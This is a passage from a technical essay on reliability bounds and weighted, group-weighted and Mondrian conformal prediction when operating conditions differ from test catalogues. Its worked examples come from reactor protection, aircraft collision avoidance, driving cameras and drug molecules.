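The first factor is the largest ratio of operating share to test share among the classes, and it equals 1 when the two mixes match. The second is the ordinary bound. Conformal methods for known operating shares use the same ratio to weight individual cases. Here the class with the largest ratio sets the whole penalty, because any remaining faults could all lie in that class.

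Bishop and Povyakalo show that a formula Ehrenberger published in 2013 can give a bound that is too low. The formula averages the ratios $q_k/n_k$ over the operating shares instead of taking the largest. Averaging would be safe only if the faults were spread out favourably.

### Five classes and 3,000 tests

Their worked example has five demand classes and 3,000 failure-free tests. If the operating shares match the test shares, the bound is 0.001 at 95% confidence. Each row of the table below shows the effect of one class being ten percentage points more common in operation than in the tests, with the other classes less common to compensate.

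| Class | Tests | Test share | Operating share | Growth of the bound | Approximate bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 17.8% | 2.3-fold | 0.0023 |
| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 28.0% | 1.6-fold | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 51-fold | 0.051 |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 34.0% | 1.4-fold | 0.0014 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 1.2-fold | 0.0012 |

The same change of ten points hardly matters for class 5 and ruins the claim for class 3. The exact bound for class 3, without the exponential approximation, is 0.040. Software that fails on 39% of class 3 demands still has a 5% chance of passing six tests, and 39% of a 10.2% share is 4%. Ehrenberger's formula gives only about 0.006 here. (The paper prints 0.0021, apparently without the factor $\ln 20$.)

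The 51-fold increase can also be read as a reduction in the number of relevant tests, from 3,000 to 3,000/51, or about 59. In a sample of 59 demands with the new mix, six would belong to class 3, and the engineers have only six class 3 tests. Most of the tests in the other four classes are surplus, and another thousand tests of class 5 would not change the bound.

Extra tests in class 3 are much more useful. Adding 300 raises the total by 10% and allows class 3 to become ten percentage points more common without affecting the bound. The worst case is then a ten-point rise in class 1, which could still raise the bound to 0.0023. (The paper's table gives 0.0022, but its formula and text both give a factor of 2.3.) With 300 extra tests in every class, 1,500 in all, the bound stays at 0.001 whichever class grows by up to ten points.

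Padding takes even fewer extra tests when the classes are truly rare. Bishop and Povyakalo suggest a minimum of five tests per class. For 50 very rare classes, that adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed for a bound of 0.001 at 99% confidence. The bound then holds as long as none of the 50 makes up more than about 0.11% of real demands. Mistaking a fairly common class for a rare one is the serious error, because a class can add at most its share of real demands to the failure probability.

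### The price of knowing nothing about frequencies

An engineer who knows only that no class exceeds some operating share $q_{\max}$ can still get a bound, by running

$$n_k = \frac{q_{\max}}{\text{target}}\,\ln(1/\alpha)$$

failure-free tests in every class. If no class makes up more than a tenth of demands, a target of 0.001 at 95% confidence takes 300 tests per class. If the engineer knows nothing at all, $q_{\max}$ is 1 and each class needs about 3,000. Any one of them might account for all future demands, so each has to support the claim alone. The five classes in the example would need 15,000 tests instead of 3,000.

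Bishop and Povyakalo show that the formula's classes can be groups of inputs to any program, so they can also be the cells of an operating domain. VerticalCAS, the aircraft system in the DLR study, has 76,416 cells. Without deployment frequencies for them, a bound of 0.001 would take about 229 million failure-free tests, but the DLR file has fewer than two million rows.

Suppose instead that the system passes one test in each cell, the minimum for the DLR criterion, so scenario coverage is 100%. If every cell is equally common in use, the bound on the failure probability is 0.00004 at 95% confidence. If all real encounters fall in one cell, only that cell's test is relevant, and the bound is 0.95.

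### What the formula still takes for granted

The classes must be complete. A class without tests adds its whole operating share to the bound, however many tests the engineers run on the other classes, just as a cell dropped from the aircraft catalogue does.

The classes must also be disjoint, meaning that only one kind of demand can occur at a time. If a fire can cut the power while a coolant pipe is leaking, the combination needs its own class and tests.

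Within each class, as within a cell, the tests must vary as real demands do. If half the real pipe breaks are small leaks and all the tests simulate large ones, the small leaks are in effect an untested class. Researchers at the University of Bristol found the inference in statistical testing easier than the preparation, which required new probabilistic models of how reactor accidents unfold and new ways of defining tests so that the sampling was truly random.

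Ladkin and Littlewood give two examples of how this can go wrong. In the first, a particular combination of inputs puts some critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it does not perform its normal function. The supplier's operating records usually leave this mode out. If that combination occurs now and then in a new application, the software will fail there, even though its past record is perfect and the old and new input distributions are otherwise the same. In the second example, a developer assured assessors that the software did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. Nobody had thought to record GPS reception as a condition, so no list of classes would have included it.

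They conclude that the past and future distributions must be identical, "not merely similar". This is stricter than the mathematics requires. If 0.1% of demands change, the failure probability can rise by at most 0.001. A rise of that size is negligible for a conformal predictor with a 90% target, but for a protection system with a claimed failure probability of 0.001, it could double the figure. Engineers therefore have to know the operating shares more precisely when they claim a lower failure probability.

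### Later work on uncertain profiles

Software engineers outside the nuclear industry have the same difficulty. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) notes that the exact operational profile is difficult or impossible to know before release. In its numerical example, a tester who plans for the wrong profile delivers much less reliable software than the best plan would. The paper proposes choosing tests that do reasonably well across all plausible profiles. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) comes closer to Bishop and Povyakalo's padding, because its method identifies the parts of the profile where a change in use would raise the risk most and assigns extra tests to them.

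Two papers from 2022 relax a different condition, the independence of the tests. Both use conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only a few prior beliefs about the software and the method assumes the worst about everything else. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* gives bounds for tests that may influence one another, but the probability of each test case must still match its probability in operation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* adds that a long run without failures can be a reason for suspicion, because a fault in the testing may be hiding failures. Assessors should rule this out before they count the run as evidence of reliability.

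Bishop and Povyakalo's derivation does not depend on how the software works, so in principle it covers a neural network that stays fixed after testing. The practical conditions are harder to meet for a self-driving car, because the tester has to decide what the car should have done in each scene, whereas a reactor test has an obvious right answer.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, consider a more modest claim than a failure rate for self-driving cars, that a fleet will probably have no mishap over a limited future period. If assessors are 90% sure beforehand that the self-driving function has no dangerous design fault, then after a period without mishaps they can be at least 94% confident of no mishap over a future period five times as long. For example, two months without a mishap in a one-year pilot would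 support that confidence for the remaining ten months.

If the fleet grows at a constant rate, its future mileage accumulates faster, so the same evidence covers only about 1.45 times the period already driven. Bishop and colleagues doubt that many people would accept evidence from development alone as grounds for prior confidence in the very low accident rates society expects, especially for functions based on machine learning.

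Their calculation still assumes a stable operational profile, meaning that the vehicles keep driving in the same environments, at the same times and on the same kinds of trips. An operator who expanded from dry suburbs to a snowy city centre during the ten months would need new evidence.

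## Reweighting a grid of scenarios in conformal prediction

If engineers know the operating shares, they can sometimes restore a conformal bound by weighting the cases they already have instead of running new tests. The guarantee then depends on $q_k/n_k$, the operating share of cell $k$ divided by the number of cases in it. The same ratio determines how much Bishop and Povyakalo's failure bound grows.

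In the simplest setting, the scenarios are divided into a grid of cells. The engineers know which cell each catalogue case belongs to, and they know from field records what share of real use falls in each cell. The catalogue differs from real use only in the proportions of the cells.

### Weights for whole cells

Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, derive the guarantee for this setting. Their example is a study of students in a city where some schools are more willing to take part than others. The sample's mix of schools therefore differs from the city's, but the researchers choose students at random within each school. With cells in place of schools, the procedure is as follows.

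1. Compute the score of every catalogue case, as in ordinary split conformal prediction.
2. Give each case in cell $k$ the weight $q_k/n_k$. The weights in a cell then add up to its operating share, and all the weights together add up to one.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and add up their weights in that order until the total reaches $1-\alpha$. The score at that point is the threshold.
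4. For a new case, return every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

These are the usual weights, operating share divided by catalogue share, except that step 2 also divides them by the total number of cases. If the catalogue cases are independent random draws from their cells, the procedure guarantees

$$\text{coverage probability in use} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\max_k\left(\frac{q_k}{n_k}\right).$$

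The subtracted term is the largest weight of any single case.

The proof extends the rank argument for ordinary conformal prediction. If the new case falls in cell $k$, it is exchangeable with the $n_k$ catalogue cases there, so swapping it with any of them changes no probabilities. A swap replaces one score of weight $q_k/n_k$ in the sorted list, which shifts the running total at any point by at most that weight. Averaging over all the swaps reduces the problem to finding how much of the catalogue's weight lies at or below the threshold, after allowing for that shift. By step 3, this is at least $1-\alpha$ minus the largest weight.

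Bhattacharyya and Barber also give a corrected version that guarantees the full $1-\alpha$. For a new case in cell $k$, it keeps adding weights until the total reaches $1-\alpha+q_k/n_k$. To use this version, the system must recognise which cell a new case belongs to, which the basic version does not require.

The weights should use the number of cases actually in the catalogue. In a simulation with five groups and 100 calibration cases, Bhattacharyya and Barber found that weights based on group sizes in a separate sample tended to give too little coverage, while weights based on the calibration set's own counts did not. If a group has too many calibration cases by chance, weighting by the calibration counts corrects for this by giving each of those cases less weight.

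### Three cells and 1,000 cases

Suppose a delivery firm uses the camera system that estimates the distance to the car ahead. The system's operating domain has three cells, and the firm does half its driving on wet nights.

| Cell | Catalogue cases | Operating share | Weight of each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 500 | 20% | 0.04% |
| Dry night | 480 | 30% | 0.0625% |
| Wet night | 20 | 50% | 2.5% |

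Each wet-night case carries 2.5% of the total weight, so a nominal 90% becomes a guaranteed 87.5%.

Most of that loss can occur. Suppose every wet-night score is larger than every score in the other two cells. The other 980 cases then come first in the sorted list and contribute half the total weight. Reaching 90% takes another 40%, which 16 wet-night cases supply, so the threshold is the 16th smallest of the 20 wet-night scores. A new wet-night case scores at or below it with probability 16/21, or 76%. The threshold covers all cases from the other two cells, so the overall coverage probability in deployment is 88.1%. The corrected version uses the 17th smallest wet-night score instead and reaches 90.5%.

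Without weights, the threshold would be the 901st smallest of the 1,000 scores, which is below every wet-night score. The system would miss the true distance on every wet night, and its coverage probability in use would be under 50%.

Adding cases reduces the loss only if they are in the right cell. Another 80 wet-night cases would cut the loss from 2.5 percentage points to 0.5, while another 500 daytime cases would leave it unchanged. A catalogue of only 100 cases, with 20, 30 and 50 in the three cells, would have a loss of one percentage point.

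Bhattacharyya and Barber ran a simulation to see whether a single small group can do this much harm when all the others are large. They set a target of 80%, used between 5 and 50 equally common groups, and repeated each setting 2,000 times. They compared three catalogues: one with a single case in every group, one with 100 cases in every group, and one with 100 cases in every group but one, which had a single case. With few groups, the catalogue with one small group fell nearly as far short of the target as the one where every group was small. With many groups, all three came close to 80%.

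They also work out a similar example exactly. With a single case in the critical group, coverage is 70% for five groups and 79% for 50. Both the simulation and this example are deliberately unfavourable, because the small group's scores lie where the threshold falls. Bhattacharyya and Barber expect the average group size to matter more than the smallest in a typical problem.

### One case per cell can be enough

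The guarantee doesn't require a minimum number of cases per cell. If 1,000 cells are equally common in use and each holds one case, every weight is 0.1% and the bound is 89.9%. Even on the 76,416-cell VerticalCAS grid, one case per cell would support that bound if no cell made up more than 0.1% of encounters. A full catalogue can therefore support a coverage bound when combined with known operating shares, but not by itself.

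Similarly, an opinion poll with one interview in each of 1,000 districts can give a good estimate for the country but little information about any one district. The bound likewise applies to the average, so coverage may be far below 89.9% in some cells.

Reweighting works only if the engineers know each cell's share of use and no cell with few cases has a large share. If a cell makes up 30% of use and holds a single case, that case carries 30% of the weight and the guarantee drops to 60%. Each case must also be a random draw from the real cases in its cell.

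The catalogue does not have to be full. Bhattacharyya and Barber treat an empty cell as if it held one case with an infinitely large score. If empty cells make up 4% of use, the threshold rises to compensate, and the formula above still holds with the maximum taken over the filled cells. If they make up more than 10%, the running total never reaches 90%, and the method returns every possible answer. No other method avoids this without further assumptions. When the answer is a real number, any method with a 90% guarantee must then return intervals of infinite average length.

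An assessor who wants only an average bound should therefore ask what share of real use falls in the empty cells. The number of empty cells is less informative, because a single cell might account for 20% of use while a thousand others together account for 0.1%.

### Designed cases and random cases

Engineers usually choose the cases in a catalogue rather than drawing them at random. They take a value in the middle of each range, or at its edge, or the worst conditions they can think of. The new case is then not exchangeable with the catalogue cases in its cell, so the swap that the proof depends on is no longer valid.

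If the designed cases are harder for the system than random ones, the bound still holds. Their scores tend to be higher, which raises the threshold and makes the prediction sets larger than necessary. But engineers can misjudge what is hard. Suppose they fill the wet-night cell with heavy rain on unlit roads, while reflections from shop signs in light rain cause more camera errors. The threshold may then be too low for ordinary wet nights in town. If the prediction sets cover only 75% of real wet-night cases instead of 90%, the delivery firm loses 7.5 percentage points of coverage, even though its operating shares are exactly right. Reweighting the cells cannot correct this, because the wet-night cell contains no cases with those reflections.

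*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes drawing test cases at random from a model of the operating domain and applies the idea to driverless trains. The model assigns a probability to each cell. A tester draws a cell according to these probabilities and then draws exact values uniformly from its ranges. The engineer no longer chooses the cases, but real values may not be uniform within a range. For example, if the speed limit is 50 km/h, most real speeds in a cell for 50 to 60 km/h may be close to 50 km/h.

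Smaller cells would reduce the problem. Wiesbrock suggests dividing the domain until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within a cell, so that it matters little which case the tester picks. He concedes that doing this systematically is hardly possible with realistic resources. Conformal prediction would require even more uniform cells, with the same distribution of scores throughout each one, because the threshold depends on the whole distribution.

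### What wrong shares cost

Suppose the engineers calculate the weights from assumed shares $\hat q_k$, while the true shares are $q_k$. The guarantee then applies only to the assumed mix. As with the gap between catalogue and use, the loss is at most the spread in coverage between cells multiplied by the fraction of cases that would have to change cell. That fraction is half the sum of the share errors without their signs. In the worst case, coverage is full in every cell whose share the engineers overestimated and zero in the others, so the loss is the whole half-sum. This gives

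$$\text{coverage probability in use} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\max_k\left(\frac{\hat q_k}{n_k}\right)-\frac12\sum_k|\hat q_k-q_k| .$$

If wet nights make up 55% of the firm's driving instead of 50%, and daytime 15% instead of 20%, the last term is five percentage points, so the guarantee drops from 87.5% to 82.5%.

The actual loss is usually smaller, because coverage seldom varies from 0% to 100% between cells. Wiesbrock's example is a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, which gives an accuracy of 90.7%. If the true ratio were three to four, the shares would be wrong by 14 percentage points, but accuracy would fall only to 89.3%. Wiesbrock also reports that even rough probability models gave much better results in his group's experiments than choosing test cases by combinatorial methods. Rough shares can therefore improve an estimate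 a great deal, but to improve the guarantee in the same way, the engineers would also need evidence of how much coverage varies between cells.

A claim of 99.9% coverage allows a miss rate of only 0.1%, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in a scenario's share of field cases could double the number of misses, as it could for a reactor protection system. Estimating a share near 50% to within 0.1 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes nearly a million independent cases from the field.

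Bhattacharyya and Barber show that if the engineers use the cell proportions in $m$ random field cases as their shares, the extra loss is at most $1/(m+1)$ on average. With 999 field cases, that is 0.1 percentage points. The average is over all the samples the engineers might have drawn, and it is small because errors in different directions largely cancel. For any one sample, the safe limit is still the half-sum of errors. The engineers don't need to know the answers for the field cases, because they only have to sort them into cells. But the cases must be random draws from future use, so logs from a dry summer will not give the right shares for winter.

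Operators often know how common each condition is but not how often conditions occur together. If 20% of driving is on wet roads and 30% is at night, wet nights could make up anywhere from 0% to 20% of driving. In Wiesbrock's method, engineers state the separate frequencies and describe how the conditions depend on each other, and an algorithm calculates the combined probabilities. Any mistake in the described dependencies carries over into those probabilities.

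Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues use the same half-sum in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) to measure how far a set of driving scenarios is from real conditions. They demonstrate it on 32 cells, combining two values each of weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed. The true shares of the cells are unknown, so they estimate the shares from limited data by Bayesian methods and report a range for the distance. The range shows how much the estimate depends on the assessor's prior beliefs. Engineers cannot simply subtract its upper end from the coverage bound, because the upper end is not a proven limit on the distance.

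Another approach is to enlarge the prediction sets to allow for the uncertainty. In *CS-WCP*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) calculate confidence intervals for both the catalogue shares and the operating shares. Their prediction set includes every answer that the weighted method would return for some combination of shares within those intervals. Guaranteed coverage is 90% minus the small probability that an interval misses its true share, provided the cells themselves have not changed.

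They tested this on language models that grade other models' answers. The prediction sets had two possible members, and the target coverage was 90%. Across 336 artificial changes of mix, the method's coverage averaged 97.3%, compared with 95.4% for ordinary conformal prediction. Coverage fell below 90% in 13 of the tests with the method and in 44 with ordinary conformal prediction. Even with the exact shares, coverage fell below 90% in 27 tests, partly because each test set held only about 50 or 150 cases.

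Much of this protection came from larger sets, which held an average of 1.74 of the two possible answers. Ordinary conformal prediction with a stricter target of 92.5% produced sets of the same size and fell short in 16 tests. The new method's advantage is that the measured uncertainty in the shares determines how conservative it is, whereas Shihab and Afrin found the 92.5% setting by looking at the results.

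### Features that the grid does not record

Even exact shares and random sampling from the catalogue's source may not be enough if the cells leave out something that affects the system. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that such omissions are likely for machine learning. People describe an operating domain by road layout, weather and other things that matter to them, while a neural network receives arrays of numbers. The conditions the network finds difficult may not be the ones that are difficult for a driver, such as fog or rain.

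They show a photograph of street art on a building that the object detector YOLOv5 labelled as a bus. A catalogue might contain many daytime scenes of dry urban streets but no murals. In a city with many murals, the network would then receive different images from those catalogued for the same cell. If that cell made up 40% of use, and a tenth of its real cases had a mural that caused a miss, coverage could fall by up to four percentage points even if all the recorded parameters and operating shares were correct.

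Ryan and McDermid warn that detailed human-made domains can create false confidence. They propose examining the network to find out which conditions it actually handles, then using the results to plan monitoring and other safeguards. They are unsure how feasible this is. If it worked, engineers could add the features it revealed to the grid, although each new feature would divide the existing cases among more cells.

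The relation between conditions and right answers can also change. For example, the same image might call for a different decision after traffic rules change. Shihab and Afrin subtract one penalty from their bound for this kind of change and another for changes in the conditions within a cell. Field data without known answers cannot put an upper limit on either penalty. To guarantee 90% coverage however the right answers changed, a method for two possible answers would need prediction sets that contain at least 1.8 answers on average.

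A sample of field cases with known answers can expose the problem. Shihab and Afrin's check found a significant difference within cells in 71 of 336 tests when they moved between real tasks. It found none in artificial mixtures, where only the cells' shares had changed. Finding no difference does not prove that the cells match, because the check compares only averages and may miss small differences.

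### A separate threshold for each cell

Engineers who do not know the operating shares can calibrate every cell separately, which is called Mondrian conformal prediction. They apply the ordinary procedure to the scores in one cell at a time and use the resulting threshold for new cases in that cell. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that exchangeable cases remain exchangeable within a cell, so the rank argument also holds there. Coverage is then at least $1-\alpha$ in every cell and therefore for any mix of cells.

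In the delivery example, this gives a better guarantee than weighting. The wet-night threshold becomes the 19th smallest of 20 scores, which a new wet-night case meets with probability 19/21, or 90.5%. The bound is 90% for every cell, and the firm can change its routes without recalculating anything. But the system has to recognise the cell of each new case.

Every cell now needs the usual minimum of $1/\alpha-1$ calibration cases, which is 9 for a 90% target, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. The 20 wet-night cases are too few for a 99% target, and the VerticalCAS grid would need about 76 million cases for 99.9%.

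*Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) shows that the minimum also applies to other procedures that use only the cell's own cases. Suppose a cell has eight catalogue cases and one new case, and exactly one of the nine has an enormous error. With probability 1/9 it is the new case, and the eight catalogue cases then give no sign of it. Since 1/9 is more than 10%, a fixed rule that sees only these eight cases must return every answer when none of them shows an enormous error. The result does not rule out methods that use information from other cells, but such methods need assumptions about how the cells are related.

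Just above the minimum, coverage changes in steps. With 18 cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the largest score, and coverage is 94.7%. One more case allows the second largest score and brings coverage down to exactly 90%. The survey data in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) have between 32 and 355 cases per group. The formula in the paper gives expected coverage of 90.9% for the smallest group and 90.2% for the largest, if no scores are tied. (The paper describes 93.0% and 90.3% as minimum values, but these are upper limits.)

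These figures are averages, and *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) warns that coverage in a small cell can fall far below them. With nine cases and a 90% target, a cell has a 13% chance of coverage below 80%. This variation largely averages out for an operator who uses thousands of cells about equally, but if an operator spends most of the time in a single cell, overall coverage depends mainly on that cell.

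Weighting is therefore more useful when the grid has many sparse cells and their shares are known. If the shares are unknown or changing and the grid has a few well-filled cells, separate thresholds are more useful. Both methods require the catalogue cases in each cell to vary as real cases do.

Aldirawi and Guo also study a compromise in which the groups overlap. With five two-valued conditions, engineers could set one threshold for all wet drives, another for all night drives and so on, giving ten groups instead of 32 cells, with many more cases in each. If a new case belongs to several groups, the method returns every answer that any of their thresholds allows. This guarantees 90% coverage for wet roads and for night drives, but not for wet nights. Each guarantee also depends on the operating shares within its group, such as how often wet drives take place at night.

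### Why no method can cover every group

With separate thresholds, coverage may still be poor in part of a cell. A guarantee at every exact combination of parameter values would prevent this, but for continuous parameters it makes the intervals useless, as the first section explained. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this by supposing that one exact combination has a tiny chance of occurring with an arbitrary answer. The calibration data will almost certainly not contain that combination, so no answer there can be ruled out.

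*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) asks whether a weaker guarantee is possible, one that holds for every group making up at least a fraction $\delta$ of cases, however the group is defined, rather than for every exact condition. A simple way to achieve this is to keep the overall miss rate at or below $\alpha\delta$. Even if all the misses fall in one group of size $\delta$, the miss rate in that group is then at most $\alpha$. For 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 1% of cases, the overall target would have to be 99.9%.

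Barber and colleagues prove that, when the parameters are continuous, no method can do substantially better than this in average interval length. This is because the groups can be arbitrary. They may combine scattered conditions that have nothing in common except large errors, and a limited data set cannot rule out all such combinations.

Engineers can get useful guarantees if they restrict the groups in advance, for example to the cells of a fixed grid or to conditions within some distance of a chosen point. More varied groups require more data. For a grid with five parameters, halving every range multiplies the number of cells by 32. If each cell has its own threshold, the minimum number of calibration cases grows by the same factor.

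## Reweighting when the parameters are continuous and the weights are estimated

A fine grid can leave too few cases in each cell, so engineers can instead give each case a weight that depends on its exact speed, distance or altitude. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method, called weighted conformal prediction. It guarantees the full coverage bound if the engineers know the right weight for every condition, but they usually have to estimate the weights. Even a big catalogue can provide little useful information if a few cases have very large weights.

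### How weighted conformal prediction works

Let $x$ stand for all the parameters of a case, such as speed, rain intensity and light level. Let $p(x)$ be the density of catalogue cases near $x$ and $q(x)$ the density of cases in real use. The weight is the density ratio

$$w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

the continuous version of operating share divided by catalogue share. A weight of 3 means that conditions near $x$ are three times as common in use as in the catalogue. The procedure has five steps.

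1. Compute the score and the weight of every catalogue case.
2. For a new case with parameters $x$, add $w(x)$ to the sum of the catalogue weights. Divide every weight, including the new one, by this total, so that the results add up to one.
3. Place the new case's portion at a score of infinity.
4. Sort the catalogue scores from smallest to largest and add up their portions until the total reaches $1-\alpha$. The score at that point is the threshold.
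5. Return every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

Step 3 is necessary because the new case's score depends on its unknown answer, and infinity is the most cautious guess. If the new case's portion is larger than $\alpha$, the catalogue cases' portions add up to less than $1-\alpha$, so the threshold is infinite and the method returns every possible answer. At a 90% target, this happens when the new weight is more than a ninth of the total catalogue weight.

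The proof differs from the rank argument in one step. If the $n+1$ cases are exchangeable and we know their values but not their order, each is equally likely to be the new one. When the new case comes from real use and the others from the catalogue, the probability that a given case is new is instead proportional to its weight. Weighting the scores in the same way restores the bound. The constant of proportionality cancels, so engineers need the weights only up to a common factor.

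The method assumes covariate shift, in which the distribution of the parameters may change but the distribution of outcomes given the parameters does not. At the same speed, rain and light level, the camera's errors must have the same distribution on the road as in the catalogue. The catalogue's source must also be able to produce every condition that occurs in use, or $w(x)$ would have a zero in its denominator.

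Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five parameters. They used a quarter of the data for calibration and resampled the test data so that some conditions became more common. Over 5,000 random splits with a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases before the resampling and 82.2% after it. Weighting with the true ratio restored coverage to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from split to split because weighting reduced the effective size of the calibration set.

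### How many cases the weights leave

The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would carry as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(w_1+w_2+\dots+w_n)^2}{w_1^2+w_2^2+\dots+w_n^2}.$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is $n$ if all the weights are equal and close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the others. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran ordinary conformal prediction with $n_{\text{eff}}$ calibration cases and no shift, coverage varied about as much as it had with the weights.

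Suppose a team looking for dangerous situations has collected 950 critical cases and only 50 routine ones, while real use is 95% routine.

| Kind of case | Number in catalogue | Share of use | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 950 | 5% | 0.053 | 50 |
| Routine | 50 | 95% | 19 | 950 |

The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 18,053. The effective sample size is $1{,}000^2/18{,}053$, or about 55. Collecting another 950 critical cases would leave it at 55, while another 50 routine cases would double it to 111.

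At a 90% target, 55 cases give a standard deviation in coverage of about four percentage points, compared with just under one point for 1,000 representative cases. The catalogue also limits how high the target can be. A new routine case has a weight of 19, which is 1.9% of the total in step 2. For any target above 98.1%, the method therefore returns every answer for every routine case, and routine cases make up 95% of use. A set of 1,000 representative cases would allow targets up to 99.9%.

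### Full support and large weights

If a catalogue of $n$ cases has no empty cells, every cell has a catalogue share of at least $1/n$. The weight of a cell is then at most $n$ times its operating share, so it is finite but can be as large as $n$.

The aircraft file from the DLR study shows how large a weight can get. Suppose engineers complete it by adding one row for each empty cell, and one of those cells makes up 1% of real encounters. Its single row then has a weight of about 20,000, which by itself limits the file's effective sample size to 10,000, even though the file has more than two million rows.

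Scenario coverage is therefore necessary because the ratio must be finite wherever the system operates. The group method in the last section allows empty cells only by treating their whole operating share as missed. Coverage is not sufficient, because precision depends on the size of the ratio, which full support does not limit.

Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, give an example in which this ruins the result even though the engineers know every weight exactly. With five parameters, each scaled from 0 to 1, the catalogue cases might be spread evenly over the whole domain. In use, 90% of cases might be spread the same way, while the other 10% fall in a corner where every parameter is below 0.1. That corner is one hundred-thousandth of the domain, so the weight would be about 10,000 inside it and 0.9 everywhere else.

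A catalogue of 1,000 cases has a 1% chance of containing a case from the corner. If it does, that case carries about 92% of the total weight and sets the threshold almost by itself. Wang and Goel choose scores that are lowest in the corner, so the system then misses every case outside it, and coverage in use drops to about 10%. (They state a miss rate of around 80%, but their formula gives 90%.) In the other 99% of catalogues, coverage is about 91%. Average coverage across catalogues is still just over 90%, so the theorem holds, even though one team in a hundred would have a system that misses about 90% of cases.

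### Weights from a classifier

Engineers seldom know $q(x)$, but they may have many field records without known answers. A common way to estimate the weights is to train a classifier to tell these records apart from the catalogue cases. If the classifier gives a case a probability $\hat p$ of coming from the field, the odds $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$ estimate the density ratio up to a constant factor.

This worked well on the wing data, where coverage averaged 91.0% with two classifiers. The test was favourable because the data had only five parameters and one of the classifiers, logistic regression, had exactly the right form. The other, a random forest, sometimes gave a case a 100% probability of coming from the field, which made its weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues prevented this by keeping the forest's probabilities between 1% and 99%.

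When the probability is close to one, as it is wherever the catalogue is thin, a small error in the probability causes a large error in the odds. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, prove that a classifier with an arbitrarily small error can produce arbitrarily large errors in the weights. For example, if the true probability is 99%, the odds are 99. A classifier that estimates 99.99% is wrong by less than one percentage point, but its estimated odds are 9,999.

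Wang and Goel show that fitting the ratio directly by least squares, another common approach, can fail in the same place. In their corner example, most catalogues of 1,000 cases have none from the corner, while a field sample of that size has about 100. The fitted weight there is then the largest allowed, 100,000 instead of 10,000, because the catalogue has no corner cases to show that this is too large.

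Lei and Candès proved in 2021 that errors in the weights reduce average coverage by at most half their average size. This is the continuous version of the half-sum for wrong shares. The average error in the corner example is 1.8, so the bound allows a loss of up to 90 percentage points. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) also says that correct coverage requires a ratio that is exact or well approximated.

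Laghuvarapu and colleagues propose kernel mean matching instead. This method weights the catalogue so that the averages of a large family of functions of the parameters match those in the field sample. It does not compute a density ratio, and it caps each weight at 30. They compared the methods on five collections of drug molecules. The test set was the 15% of molecules farthest from the centre of each collection, so the calibration data represented them poorly. The table shows how far coverage was from the target, in percentage points, averaged over targets from 50% to 90% and five training runs.

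| Dataset | No weights | Logistic classifier | Kernel mean matching | Kernel mean matching, half the test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Tox21 | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| BBB-Martins | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| AMES | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| hERG | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

The classifier helped greatly on Tox21, but on HIV it was worse than using no weights. The last column has the best results because the method first discards the half of the test molecules that the calibration data support least. In drug discovery, chemists can reasonably set a molecule aside, but a vehicle cannot skip half of its journeys, so its operator would have to exclude the poorly supported conditions from the operating domain or hand control to someone else.

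A small effective sample size also weakens the method's theoretical guarantee. Laghuvarapu and colleagues bound the coverage error using three terms, which account for the remaining mismatch, how well the method's functions can describe the scores, and chance. At 95% confidence, the chance term is about $6.2/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$. For 55 effective cases it is 84 percentage points, which makes the bound useless. Reducing it to five points would take about 15,500 effective cases. Actual errors are usually much smaller than such a bound, as the table suggests.

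### Clipping the weights

Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen cap $B$ with $B$, so that no single case can dominate. It also makes the weighted catalogue differ from real use. Wang and Goel measure the lost weight as

$$\Delta_B=\text{average over the catalogue distribution of } \max(w(x)-B,\,0),$$

and compensate by raising the target from $1-\alpha$ to $1-\alpha+\Delta_B$, plus a small margin for estimation error. The prediction sets become larger in return for a more stable threshold.

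How much clipping loosens the bound depends on how much of real use has large weights. If a group makes up 0.05% of the catalogue and 1% of use, its cases have a weight of about 21. Clipping them to 1 loosens the bound by one percentage point and brings the effective sample size close to the size of the whole catalogue. In the catalogue of 950 critical and 50 routine cases, the cases with large weights represent 95% of use. A cap of 10 would loosen the bound by 45 points, which is too much to meet a 90% target. A cap of 18 would loosen it by five points and raise the effective sample size only from 55 to 56.

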